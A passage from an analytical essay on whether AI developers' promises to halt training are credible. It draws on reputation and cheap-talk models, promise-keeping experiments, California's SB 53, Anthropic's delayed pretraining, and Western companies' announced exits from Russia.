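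An insincere company would probably have been less willing to accept these terms. If it planned to continue after a failed test, the evaluators might see both the result and the continued work, and they could say so publicly. Evaluators also strengthen other penalties. If they raised the chance of outsiders discovering a broken promise from 20 to 80 percent, a given penalty would deter four times as much.

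There are several reasons to discount the signal, however. An insincere company that thinks the trigger is unlikely may expect evaluators to find nothing worse than fast progress, which investors may welcome. It might also count on using its redaction rights, or on ending a voluntary arrangement before a crisis. Anthropic and other developers also signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A pledge they all made can't distinguish between them, though letting evaluators in might.

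The arrangement may also have brought Anthropic benefits that offset its burdens. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that competitors then became interested in copying it. An insincere company would get the same recruiting benefit, as long as recruits believed it. Trent (2026) argues in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the call to slow the "frontier" works "like a moat" around the leading companies. If governments required every frontier developer to host evaluators, as Amodei has urged, Anthropic would already have a system that its competitors still had to build. This gives even a cynical company a reason to go first, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up its veto.

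### A postponed training run

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month because it wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and the weights are the numbers that store what it has learned. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) notes that the company did not name the model, give the date, or say whether the launch schedule changed. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how much the delay cost the company.

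On November 30, Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model had moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This may be the same postponement. He gave better alignment as a second reason and said no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees were moving from the teams that build more capable models to safety projects. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei left open a longer delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.

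Six weeks is a meaningful delay in this industry. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks as it made in twelve weeks during the earlier period. It gives up less than that, because the delay covers only pretraining and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that other research and development continues.

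Protecting weights is also profitable. Suppose a delay costs 1, a theft would cost 20, and the extra security lowers the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The delay then reduces losses from theft by 2 on average, so a company that cared only about profit would choose it too. The prospectus gives this motive, along with protecting intellectual property, so the delay it describes is weak evidence of a willingness to halt. Work on alignment is less obviously profitable, though customers also avoid products that misbehave.

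Even a delay made purely for safety would reveal little about whether a company would halt, unless the delay cost nearly as much as a halt. Suppose the most that companies would give up for safety is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a halt would cost 60. Before seeing any delay, the inspector thinks 40 percent of companies would halt. A delay that costs 10 but brings 4 in security and goodwill rules out only companies that would give up less than 6, so the share that would halt rises to 40/94, or about 43 percent. If the delay cost 40 with the same benefit, the share would rise to about 63 percent.

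The timing made the announcement somewhat less costly. Amodei made it eleven days after the shares began trading, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the offering had already raised $81 billion. A fall in the share price could no longer reduce that sum. But the company had told investors about a delay before they bought, and *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the company warned them that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth.

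Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't. At other times, he thinks, circumstances leave it no choice in ways that are hard to see from outside. Forced acts are weak evidence of sincerity, since an insincere company would have acted the same way.

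### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

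Two of the law's rules bear directly on announcements about halting. A developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, which ties its hands. It also violates the law if it makes a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, which exposes it to a penalty for lying. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can seek the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

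At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million, the maximum fine, in about eight minutes. If a halt cost it 1 percent of one quarter's revenue, it would lose $170 million, or 170 times that fine. Suppose a fully believed promise to halt is worth $100 million to a developer and the trigger has a 10 percent chance of occurring. By the earlier calculation, the penalty would have to be $1 billion to deter every bluff. A court might count several violations, and a finding against the developer would bring bad publicity, but the fine alone is far too small to make a company halt when it would rather not.

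The law also doesn't require a developer to promise to halt. A developer that has made such a promise in its framework can remove it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the managers expect a failed test, they may be able to change the promise before they break it.

Compliance is weak evidence of sincerity because it is compulsory. Anthropic's endorsement of the bill in September 2025 was voluntary, but the company already published a safety policy of the kind the bill required, and the new duties would also bind its large competitors. An insincere company in the same position could have endorsed the bill with little to lose and gained goodwill from regulators.

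Outsiders can learn more from the framework itself. A developer can be fined for breaking a specific rule but hardly for breaking a promise to "take appropriate measures", so the law gives it a reason to write vaguely. A developer that still commits to halting at a defined test result, and names who decides, accepts a small risk of a fine that it could have avoided. That makes the commitment slightly better evidence of its intentions than a press release with the same words. If the developer later deletes the commitment, it has to publish that change too.

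## Reputation, and why it may fail when it matters most

The largest fine under California's law is too small to make a big developer halt, but a developer that breaks a promise can also lose the trust of regulators, customers and recruits. Fear of that loss can make a company keep a promise that no court would enforce. How much the company will give up to keep it depends on how much it expects to gain from trust in later years.

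### How much a promise can withstand

Suppose the inspector believes the company until it breaks a promise, then never believes it again. Her trust is worth v a year to the company. The company values a gain next year at δ times the same gain this year, where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a gain of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes next year and 0.81 if it comes the year after.

Breaking a promise brings a one-time gain g, which is the cost the company avoids by not keeping it. In exchange, the company loses v in every later year. Those losses add up to

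$$\delta v+\delta^2v+\delta^3v+\dots=\frac{\delta v}{1-\delta}$$

so the company keeps its promise only if

$$g\le\frac{\delta v}{1-\delta}$$

With v = 1 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 9. The company would keep a promise to publish an embarrassing test result at a cost of 2, or to postpone a product at a cost of 8. But if a halt would cost 20, it would continue after a failed test and accept the distrust. The inspector can make the same calculation, so she can believe the company's smaller promises and still doubt that it would halt.

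The limit would rise to 20 if δ were about 0.95 or if trust were worth 2.2 a year. A binding contract with a penalty of 11 would also fill the gap.

Reputation fails when the gain from breaking a promise today is large compared with the future value of being trusted. High stakes alone don't cause this. If the company were ten times as large, both g and v might be ten times as large, and it would make the same choice. A fast-growing developer has more reason to protect its name because its future value of trust is larger. If the value of trust starts at 1 next year and then grows by 5 percent a year, the limit rises from 9 to about 16.

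The limit of 9 also assumes that the inspector always discovers a broken promise and never forgives it. If she had only a 20 percent chance of discovering it, the limit would be 1.8. If she forgave the company after three years, it would be 2.4. She may well forgive it, since ignoring the company hurts her too. In the simplest model that Kivinen and Kuzmics study, a more durable punishment is for the receiver to keep listening but sometimes choose the action the sender likes least. For example, the inspector could keep reading the company's reports but supervise it more heavily than they warrant.

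Anyone judging a company by its record has to decide what counts as a broken promise. A company can withdraw a promise before having to act on it, as Anthropic did when it removed a pause commitment from its safety policy.

### Promises to voters

Politicians face the same condition when they make campaign promises. *Political Reputations and Campaign Promises* (Aragonès, Palfrey and Postlewaite, 2006) models two candidates who compete in repeated elections. Policies lie on a line from −1 to 1, with the median voter at 0. The candidates care only about policy, and their preferred policies change from one election to the next. Voters know these preferences and believe a candidate who has never broken a promise, as long as the new promise isn't too far from the policy the candidate prefers.

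How far a credible promise can be from the candidate's preference depends on δ. If δ is 0.5 or less, voters believe no promise that differs from the preference, and if it is 0.75 or more, they believe any promise. At 0.6, the greatest credible distance is 0.38, so a candidate who prefers a policy of 0.8 can promise 0.42 and win votes. If the same candidate promises 0.2, voters ignore the promise and expect 0.8. Similarly, a company that promises to halt at the first sign of trouble may persuade fewer people than one that promises a month's pause after a serious failure.

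The voters already know what the candidates want, so the promises tell them nothing new about the candidates. Aragonès and colleagues point out that the same policies could result without promises, much as announcements added nothing in Bassetto's model when households knew everything the government knew. The promises are useful because they give millions of voters a common standard for judging the winner. A published trigger could do the same for a developer's regulators, customers and staff, who would otherwise each have their own idea of when the developer should stop.

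Candidates in the model never break their promises, because they make only those they will want to keep. Aragonès and colleagues expect some broken promises if circumstances can change between the election and the decision. A developer may promise to halt, expecting a cost of 5, then find when the test fails that the cost is 20.

Voters can only reward a good record if they know about it. In *Making Policies Matter*, Cruz, Keefer and colleagues collected promises from candidates in consecutive mayoral elections in the Philippines and gave them to randomly chosen voters. Voters who learned about both current and past promises rewarded incumbents who had kept theirs. This is encouraging evidence that reputation can work where vote buying is common, but the researchers had to supply the record.

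### Building trust in order to spend it

The inspector usually doesn't know what a company wants, so she looks at its record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender that may be a friend or an enemy, and who can learn which only from the sender's conduct over time. An enemy can therefore gain by telling the truth while little is at stake, building trust that it can exploit when a lie is worth more.

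A two-year example shows how this affects the value of a good record. A sincere company keeps every promise. An insincere one can gain 1 this year by breaking a small promise, but the inspector would then know it is insincere. If she relaxes supervision next year, it can break its promise to halt and gain 20, which is equivalent to gaining 18 today. She relaxes supervision only if she is at least 50 percent sure the company is sincere.

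If she starts out 60 percent confident that a company is sincere, every insincere company keeps the small promise, since it gives up 1 to gain 18. Sincere and insincere companies then have identical records, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her confidence stays at 60 percent. She relaxes supervision, and the four companies in ten that are insincere take advantage of her.

An inspector who starts out more suspicious learns more from a company's record. Suppose she initially puts the chance that a company is sincere at 25 percent. If every insincere company kept the small promise, a clean record would leave her estimate unchanged and she would trust nobody, so insincere companies would gain nothing from the sacrifice. If none kept it, a clean record would prove sincerity, and an insincere company would benefit from keeping the promise to appear sincere. In equilibrium, a third of the insincere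 companies keep it, which raises her estimate for a company with a clean record to 50 percent. She then relaxes supervision one time in eighteen, just often enough to make the sacrifice worthwhile for an insincere company.

Even in this case, a promise to halt from a company with a perfect record has no better than an even chance of being kept. The record would prove sincerity only if the company would have gained more than 18 by breaking the earlier promise, because an insincere company would then have broken it. A developer that has published every promised report on time has shown that it keeps promises with similar stakes.

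In many relationships, people protect themselves by risking a little at first and more later, as a bank does when it starts a new customer with a small loan. This is harder with a halt, because even postponing a training run usually costs far less than halting.

### When the end is in sight

The argument so far assumes that trust will be valuable in some later year. If everyone knows that the company will close in ten years, it has no reason in the tenth year to keep a promise it would gain by breaking. An inspector who knows the company is insincere expects this, so nothing it does in the ninth year can earn her trust in the tenth, and it breaks its promises in the ninth year too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. If the inspector is unsure whether the company is sincere, this unraveling stops for a while, because an insincere company still gains by passing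 for a sincere one, but her uncertainty gives it no reason to keep its promises in the final year.

Reputation also weakens when the interaction is likely, but not certain, to end. Aragonès and colleagues interpret δ as a candidate's patience multiplied by the probability of running again. We can interpret δ the same way for a company that might stop needing the inspector's trust.

| Chance each year that trust still matters the next year | δ, if patience is 0.9 | Largest cost a promise can withstand, with v = 1 |
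|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 4.3 |
| 70% | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.8 |

A developer might expect its reputation to stop mattering soon because it is running out of money. Its managers may also believe that their next model will put it so far ahead that it no longer needs anyone's goodwill, or that a rival's next model will ruin it. Such beliefs are most likely when models are improving quickly and AI is doing much of the research, which is also when a developer is most likely to fail a serious safety test. If so, the developer will have to act on its promise just when the threat of losing trust no longer gives it much reason to do so.

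Reputation can fail in this way even if the managers are wrong about the race. But a developer that expects to need government approval, insurance and customers for decades, whoever leads the race, still has a long future to protect. Outsiders can look for signs of what the managers believe, such as whether they describe the next model as one product among many or as the one that will decide the race.

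### Mistakes that look like lies, and lies that look like mistakes

In the two-year example, a single broken promise exposed an insincere company, but real evidence is rarely so clear. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to insiders whose own information is imperfect. Because an honest insider is sometimes wrong, a false statement doesn't prove dishonesty. A dishonest insider can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever being certain that the insider is dishonest.

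A listener can take a long time to identify a dishonest adviser. Suppose an honest adviser is wrong 20 percent of the time and a dishonest one is wrong 40 percent of the time, because some of its errors are deliberate. If the listener initially thinks the two types equally likely, one wrong statement lowers her estimate of the chance that the adviser is honest from 50 to 33 percent. Three correct statements in a row then raise it to 54 percent. If the adviser is dishonest and keeps lying at the same rate, a listener who starts at 50 percent needs about 28 statements, on average, to become 95 percent sure that it is dishonest.

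A developer may face only one decision about halting, not 28, and the test result may be open to dispute. If the developer carries on and says the test raised a false alarm, outsiders may be unable to tell an honest judgment from an excuse.

### Honest senders who don't dare to be honest

Concern for reputation can also make a sincere sender less truthful. In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision maker distorts her advice to avoid looking biased. In one of Morris's examples, a social scientist who isn't racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. She may recommend it anyway, because opposing it would make her look racist and the policy maker would then discount her advice on other subjects.

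The same thing could happen when a company tells the inspector whether a new model is safe. Suppose half of all companies are honest and share her aims, while the other half are biased and want to release every model. Each company's test is right 75 percent of the time, and the inspector later learns whether the model was safe. In Morris's model, a biased company always says "safe" if it cares equally about this decision and the next. If an honest company reports what its test shows, its report affects her estimate of its honesty as follows:

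| What the company says | What turns out to be true | Her estimate that it is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 50% |
| "Safe" | Safe | 43% |
| "Safe" | Dangerous | 20% |
| "Dangerous" | Either | 100% |

The company loses trust when it calls a model safe, even if the model turns out to be safe. If it cares enough about influencing later decisions, it calls some safe models dangerous, which makes its warnings less informative. Morris proves that when the later decisions are important enough, an adviser's concern for reputation leaves its statements with no information at all.

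Morris finds that this complete breakdown is certain only when the current decision matters little compared with later ones. For a developer deciding whether to halt, the current decision matters a great deal, so the effect is more likely to distort its routine statements about safety, including its promises. A sincere developer might think that halting alone would be a mistake because a less careful rival would take the lead. If careless developers freely say the same, the sincere one has a reason to keep that view to itself, or to promise more than it intends to do.

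Morris's result holds only when nobody else can check the company's information. If the company could prove afterwards what its test had shown, concern for its reputation could keep it truthful. Outside evaluators with access to the original results would therefore protect honest companies as well as catch dishonest ones.

### Why stated odds drift

A company, or an employee on its behalf, might give odds instead of a promise. Someone who gives odds usually wants to look well informed, and *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that reporting honestly is generally not the best way to do that.

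An employee who hears things about how the board thinks might have private information that is right 70 percent of the time. If outsiders put the chance of a halt after a failed test at 20 percent, and the employee's information points to a halt, Bayes' rule raises the chance to only 37 percent. "No halt" is still the safer prediction, so an employee who wants to be proved right makes it regardless of the information, and outsiders learn nothing. Ottaviani and Sørensen's condition implies that this employee can be honest only if outsiders initially put the chance between 30 and 70 percent, so private information is hardest to convey when it contradicts what people already believe.

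Reputation distorts forecasts of quantities in a similar way. Suppose outsiders expect a halt to last six months, the employee's own evidence points to ten, and the two are equally reliable. The honest forecast is eight. If outsiders take that forecast at face value, they will infer that the evidence pointed to ten. But the employee expects the halt to last eight months, so evidence of ten would probably look inaccurate. The employee's reputation is better served by forecasting seven, which implies evidence of eight.

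Outsiders who expect this shading will correct for it, and the employee will adjust again. Ottaviani and Sørensen show in *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006) that equilibrium forecasts are vague but no longer shaded. In one equilibrium, the employee says only whether the halt would be longer or shorter than people expect. This reduces outsiders' uncertainty, measured as variance, by 64 percent as much as an honest figure would.

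Competition has the opposite effect. When many forecasters compete for a single prize, one who stays close to the consensus is likely to share the prize with many others, so forecasters exaggerate how far they differ from the consensus. With the same numbers, the contest forecast would be about eight and a half months. Forecasters who know they are good also tend to exaggerate, since better information leads to bolder views. In the studies of real forecasters that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite, high forecasts tend to turn out too high, which fits the contest model better than shading.

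Laboratory evidence supports part of the theory. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, people whose reputation depended on seeming well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. They were also more truthful when evaluators assumed everyone told the truth. Other behavior in the experiment did not fit the standard theory.

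One remedy is to announce beforehand that forecasters will be judged only by the size of their error. Honest forecasting is then best for them, because they gain nothing by influencing what people infer about the evidence. But this works only if someone observes the outcome. Camara and Dupuis, in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, study experts whose predictions affect how much the public later learns. A developer has unusual power over this. It often runs the test that could trigger the halt, so it can state high odds of halting and design a test that its models will never fail. It also decides whether to halt, whereas Ottaviani and Sørensen's basic model assumes that forecasters can't affect the outcome.

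### When the promise belongs to an organization

So far we have treated the company as a single person with one memory and one future. An organization's name usually outlasts its members, but the people who made a promise may have left by the time the trigger is met, and those who remain share the blame for breaking it.

Reputation is in some ways a stronger constraint on an organization than on one person. A chief executive two years from retirement has a last period in sight, but the company doesn't. If she holds shares, a loss of trust lowers their price at once, because buyers care about profits earned after she leaves. Colleagues who plan to stay have a reason to stop her from using up a reputation they will inherit. And since many people in a large organization know about a failed test, a broken promise is harder to hide.

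Leadership turnover can even sustain a company's incentive to keep its promises. If outsiders became certain that the company was sincere, another kept promise would not improve their opinion of it. New leaders renew the doubt, so keeping promises continues to improve the company's reputation.

But reputation may constrain a leader less if she might not stay in charge. If she has an 80 percent chance of still being in charge next year and doesn't care what happens after she leaves, her δ falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and the limit falls from 9 to 2.6. Aragonès and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about politicians. They expect younger candidates to keep more promises, unless lack of seniority hurts their chances of winning later elections.

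Shared blame matters if the gains are shared differently. A manager might receive 10 percent of the gain from a launch, through a bonus or a promotion, but bear only 2 percent of the later loss of trust. That manager breaks any promise that costs the company more than 1.8 to keep.

Changes of leadership also make an old record less informative. Suppose the company's conduct five years ago made the inspector 75 percent sure that its leader was sincere, and she thinks 25 percent of possible successors are. If there is a 20 percent chance of a new leader each year, there is only a 33 percent chance that the same person is still in charge, so she is now 41 percent sure that the current leader is sincere. A bad record becomes less informative just as fast. A company that breaks a promise can dismiss its chief executive and ask to be trusted again, and if managers expect that to work, they have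 less reason to keep the promise.

For routine promises, the long life of the company's name probably matters more, because many people inside the company depend on it and none gains much from a single breach. For a promise to halt, the arguments that reputation is weak seem stronger. The losses from stopping would fall within months on the people making the decision, while much of the lost trust from continuing would fall on their successors. Requiring executives to hold shares for years after leaving would narrow that gap. A new chief executive who publicly repeated the promise would also narrow it, though by less, since breaking the promise would then damage her own name as well as the company's.

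## How often announced plans are carried out

An outsider can't learn from theory how often organizations keep promises that nobody can enforce, or break promises they had good reasons to keep, but experiments and the record of past announcements give some idea. Researchers see every broken promise in a laboratory experiment, but the stakes are much smaller than in real announcements. To study real announcements, someone has to judge what a company promised and whether it delivered.

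### Reporting a private number

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) tested Crawford and Sobel's model on students in Los Angeles. The sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9, and earned most by matching the secret number. The sender earned most if the choice exceeded the secret number by a fixed amount, called the bias, which both players knew. Nobody played the same partner twice.

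The most informative equilibrium is complete honesty when the bias is 0.5, but babbling is the only equilibrium when the bias is 4, half the width of the scale. The table compares the predicted correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those in the experiment. A correlation of 1 means two numbers move together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Bias | Secret number and message: predicted | Actual | Secret number and receiver's choice: predicted | Actual |
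|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but except at the smallest bias, they were more informative than the theory allows. At a bias of 4, when the message was "5", the secret number averaged 3.25, and in 44 percent of cases it was 1. Under the experiment's payoff formula, a receiver who responded to "5" by choosing 3 would have earned about 80 points on average, compared with 70 for choosing 5.

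Receivers didn't exploit this well. At a bias of 4, they averaged 65.8 points, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. They trusted the messages too much, and the senders gained as a result.

Cai and Wang explain the results partly by differences in how far ahead people think. Some senders always told the truth and some receivers always believed what they heard, while others thought one or two steps further ahead. About three quarters of the players fitted one of these types. In a session with 31 rounds, the players showed no clear sign of learning to play the equilibrium. The published version, *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006), reaches the same conclusions. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of experiments have produced the same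 pattern. Senders tend simply to add something to the true number.

This suggests that outsiders should discount a developer's stated odds of halting rather than ignore them. The case for giving them some weight is weaker when lawyers and press officers have prepared the figure, since they have more time and experience than students in a two-hour session.

### Promises between individuals

The sender could not change the secret number. In their survey of such experiments, Blume, Lai and Lim distinguish reports of private information from promises and statements of intent. A listener who hears a promise must instead judge whether the speaker will carry it out.

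In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied promises in a game with two players, A and B. If A stays out, each gets $5. If A goes in, B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or accept $10 and give A a five-in-six chance of $12. Cooperating costs B $4. A sometimes gets nothing even when B cooperates, so A can never be certain that B broke a promise. The players met only once, so B had no reputation to protect.

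In one experiment, player A could stay out or let player B decide whether to cooperate. A selfish B would never cooperate, even after promising to. But when B could first send A a note, the share of Bs who cooperated rose from 44 to 67 percent. In a second version, which paid each player $7 if A stayed out, the share rose from 25 to 49 percent. Notes from A to B had no such effect, so contact between the players alone does not explain the increase.

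In the two versions with notes from B, 48 Bs promised to cooperate and 38 of them (79 percent) did. Of the 43 who made no promise, 14 (33 percent) cooperated. Among Bs who cooperated, 73 percent had promised to, compared with 26 percent of those who didn't cooperate, a likelihood ratio of almost 3. Knowing that a B had promised raised the estimated chance of cooperation from 57 to 79 percent.

Part of that difference could arise because cooperative people are more willing to promise. But allowing notes also increased the number of people who cooperated, which would not have happened if promises only revealed who was already cooperative. Writing a promise must therefore have changed what some people did. These players tied their own hands, in the sense used earlier for contracts and fines, but the only penalty for breaking the promise was psychological.

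Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the effect to guilt. Let τ be the probability that B thinks A assigns to B's cooperation, and let γ measure how strongly B feels guilt. A then expects to receive 10τ dollars on average, and B cooperates if

$$14-10\gamma\tau<10$$

If B thinks that A is 50 percent confident, γ must be above 0.8 for B to cooperate. If a promise raises that confidence to 80 percent, a γ above 0.5 is enough. A promise can therefore bind the person who makes it simply because the listener believes it. The Bs who cooperated did think that As expected more of them. In the first version with notes, the Bs who cooperated put the As' average confidence at 73 percent, while those who didn't put it at 45 percent.

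But people who plan to cooperate may assume that others expect it. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated the two explanations by switching partners. In an experiment with 192 people in Jena, Germany, pairs exchanged messages before a random draw decided which partner would divide the money. Half of the deciders then got a new partner, who didn't know about the switch. These deciders could read the new partner's earlier conversation and see whether someone else had promised that partner cooperation.

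People who had made a promise cooperated 73 percent of the time when they kept the same partner. When they were given a new partner, they cooperated 54 percent of the time if someone else had made that partner a promise and 52 percent if no one had. Yet they thought a new partner who had received a promise expected almost as much of them as their original partner would have, so they evidently cared about keeping their own word.

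A new chief executive who inherits a promise to halt resembles Vanberg's switched players, because outsiders still expect cooperation but she never gave her word. Unlike those players, she speaks for the company that made the promise, and the company's reputation may give her additional reasons to keep it.

A promise also has little effect if it is only a formality. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced the free-form notes with a ready-made promise that B could send or not, and people behaved much as they did with no messages at all. This may help explain why players in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, who marked their intention on paper, kept only 7 of 71 promises. It also suggests that managers may feel less bound by a pledge copied from an industry template than by one they wrote themselves.

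Charness and Dufwenberg's results in that study mainly suggest that participants keep promises to avoid guilt, whereas Vanberg's suggest that they simply dislike lying, so both motives may matter. Fear of the experimenter's disapproval does not seem to explain their behavior. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the 2006 experiment under stricter anonymity, which produced results statistically indistinguishable from the original.

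### Promises made by teams

Organizations usually decide in groups. *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver* (Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment at Ohio State University in which individuals played Charness and Dufwenberg's game in some sessions and teams of two played it in others. Teammates sat at separate computers, discussed each decision in a private chat and had to agree on it. Each member received the full payoff, so teams and individuals both had $4 per person at stake.

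Individuals and teams made clear promises to cooperate almost equally often, in 57 and 56 percent of cases, but individuals kept 60 percent of theirs and teams only 27 percent. A team's clear promise was very weak evidence that it would cooperate, because teams cooperated 26 percent of the time overall when they could send messages and 21 percent when they could not. Teams that cooperated were only about 1.05 times as likely to have made a clear promise as teams that did not. For individuals, this likelihood ratio was about 1.8.

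The teams that received these promises trusted them far too much. Those that were asked put the chance of cooperation at 43 percent. After a clear promise, going in was worth $2.70 on average if the promise came from another team and $6 if it came from an individual, compared with $5 for staying out.

To test whether team members were being selfish out of loyalty to each other, the researchers had one member decide alone while a silent partner received the same payoff. If loyalty were the cause, these deciders should have been as selfish as the teams. Instead, they cooperated more than 60 percent of the time and were more likely to keep a clear promise than either teams or lone individuals. These sessions took place two years later, but new sessions with individuals gave results close to the earlier ones, so a change in the student population probably doesn't explain the difference.

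The chats suggest that discussion made it easier to break a promise. One player asked whether refusing to cooperate made them a bad person, and the teammate replied that it made them both bad people and was "worth the guilt". Teams mentioned guilt in only 8 percent of the cases in which they promised to cooperate and then didn't. Many teams had chosen their action before writing anything, and 36 percent of those that had already decided not to cooperate still sent a clear promise.

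These teams were pairs of strangers playing for a few dollars, and no outsider could catch them. A company's board has more to lose, and its minutes may later become public. Still, directors can reassure each other in the same way, which fits the earlier argument that shared blame weakens reputation. The sessions with a silent partner suggest one remedy: making a single named person responsible for the decision in front of colleagues who will be affected by its results.

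### Companies that said they would leave Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, more than 1,000 companies said they would leave Russia or suspend business there. Few announcements come closer to a promise to stop doing something profitable. Sanctions forced some companies out, but many others, such as restaurant and clothing chains, had a choice. Because the invasion had already happened, they could also see what leaving would involve.

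Researchers at Yale University produced the best-known list of these companies, grading them from A for a clean break with Russia to F for business as usual. The Kyiv School of Economics maintains a larger database. In *The Russian Business Retreat* (Sonnenfeld, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2023), the two groups report that many companies privately assured them that they were leaving but would not say so publicly. The Yale team accepted only public statements because companies could later deny private ones. The companies' reluctance to go public suggests that doing so had a downside, perhaps because the Russian authorities, customers and staff would hear the announcement too. Models with two audiences predict this pattern.

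In *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia*, Evenett and Pisani (2023) found that only 8.5 percent of companies from the European Union and the G7 countries had sold or closed at least one Russian subsidiary by the end of November 2022. Their starting list had 1,404 companies with 2,405 subsidiaries, according to the University of St. Gallen (2023).

Sonnenfeld and colleagues replied that the list was full of Russian businesses, including the internet company Yandex, and individual Russian owners. They pointed in particular to a block of 211 lines. If none of these had divested, removing them all would raise the divestment rate only from 8.5 to about 10 percent. If half the list were Russian and none of that half had divested, the rate would be about 17 percent. In a later version, Evenett and Pisani (2023) give a range of 5 to 13 percent. The objection is a fair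 criticism of the data, but it doesn't support the claim that most Western companies had left by then.

More importantly, this rate doesn't measure broken promises, because it covers every company that was present in Russia, including those that never said they would leave. Yale's figure of over 1,000 companies, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Two scientific groups clash over methodology behind exodus of Western companies* (2023), refers to those that had "curtailed operations", which is a much weaker claim than leaving, so both figures could be right.

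Sonnenfeld and colleagues concluded that virtually all the companies that had said they intended to leave Russia were in fact leaving. Their grading makes this hard to test. International Paper said in March 2022 that it would "explore strategic options" for its half of a Russian joint venture, then gave no public update for months. The researchers kept it in their lowest category because it had made no visible progress, though it did arrange a sale in January 2023. A tracker that counts inactive announcers as companies that stayed will overstate how often announced exits are carried out.

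### Two very different rates of follow-through

By July 2026, more than four years after the invasion of Ukraine, 565 companies in the Kyiv School of Economics (2026) database had left Russia completely. Another 1,373 had announced plans to leave or suspended operations, and 2,362 remained. Of the 1,938 companies that had left, announced plans to leave or suspended operations, 29 percent had completed an exit.

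The consulting firm Kept reports very different figures. It tracks over 300 foreign companies with substantial Russian assets and at least 1 billion rubles in revenue, according to the Odessa Journal. UNITED24 Media's *Over 60% of Western companies have left Russia* reports that by the end of 2024, 68.5 percent of them had decided to leave and 62 percent had left. About 90 percent of the companies that decided to leave had therefore done so.

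Both figures are misleading measures of how often companies keep their promises. The 29 percent is too low because it leaves out companies that promised only to suspend their business and have kept it suspended. It also counts some events that no company promised, such as seizures of assets. Of the 21 full exits the Kyiv School of Economics recorded in the last quarter of 2025, 11 were sales, nine were liquidations and one was a seizure.

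The 90 percent figure is probably too high, because some companies may have announced their decision only once they had a buyer, when they were almost certain to follow through. The Kyiv Independent's *62% of foreign companies from 'unfriendly' states exit Russia amid war* adds that there was no exit information for 96 companies in the sample, most of which carried on as normal. If any of these had vaguely said they would reconsider their presence, they would not count as having broken a promise. For a large company that explicitly announced a full exit, the true rate is likely to be closer to 90 percent than to 29 percent. Neither figure is a good guide to how often companies follow through on vague statements about suspending or reviewing operations.

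Even a completed exit can be hard to classify. McDonald's sold its restaurants but kept an option to buy them back within 15 years. Coca-Cola largely stopped selling its own brand but went on selling local drinks under another company name. The oil company BP said within days that it would give up its 19.75 percent stake in Rosneft, withdrew its directors and wrote off $24.4 billion. A year later, Rosneft was still paying dividends on the stake into an account that BP didn't touch. BP's exit was still incomplete, but few insincere companies would have accepted such losses.

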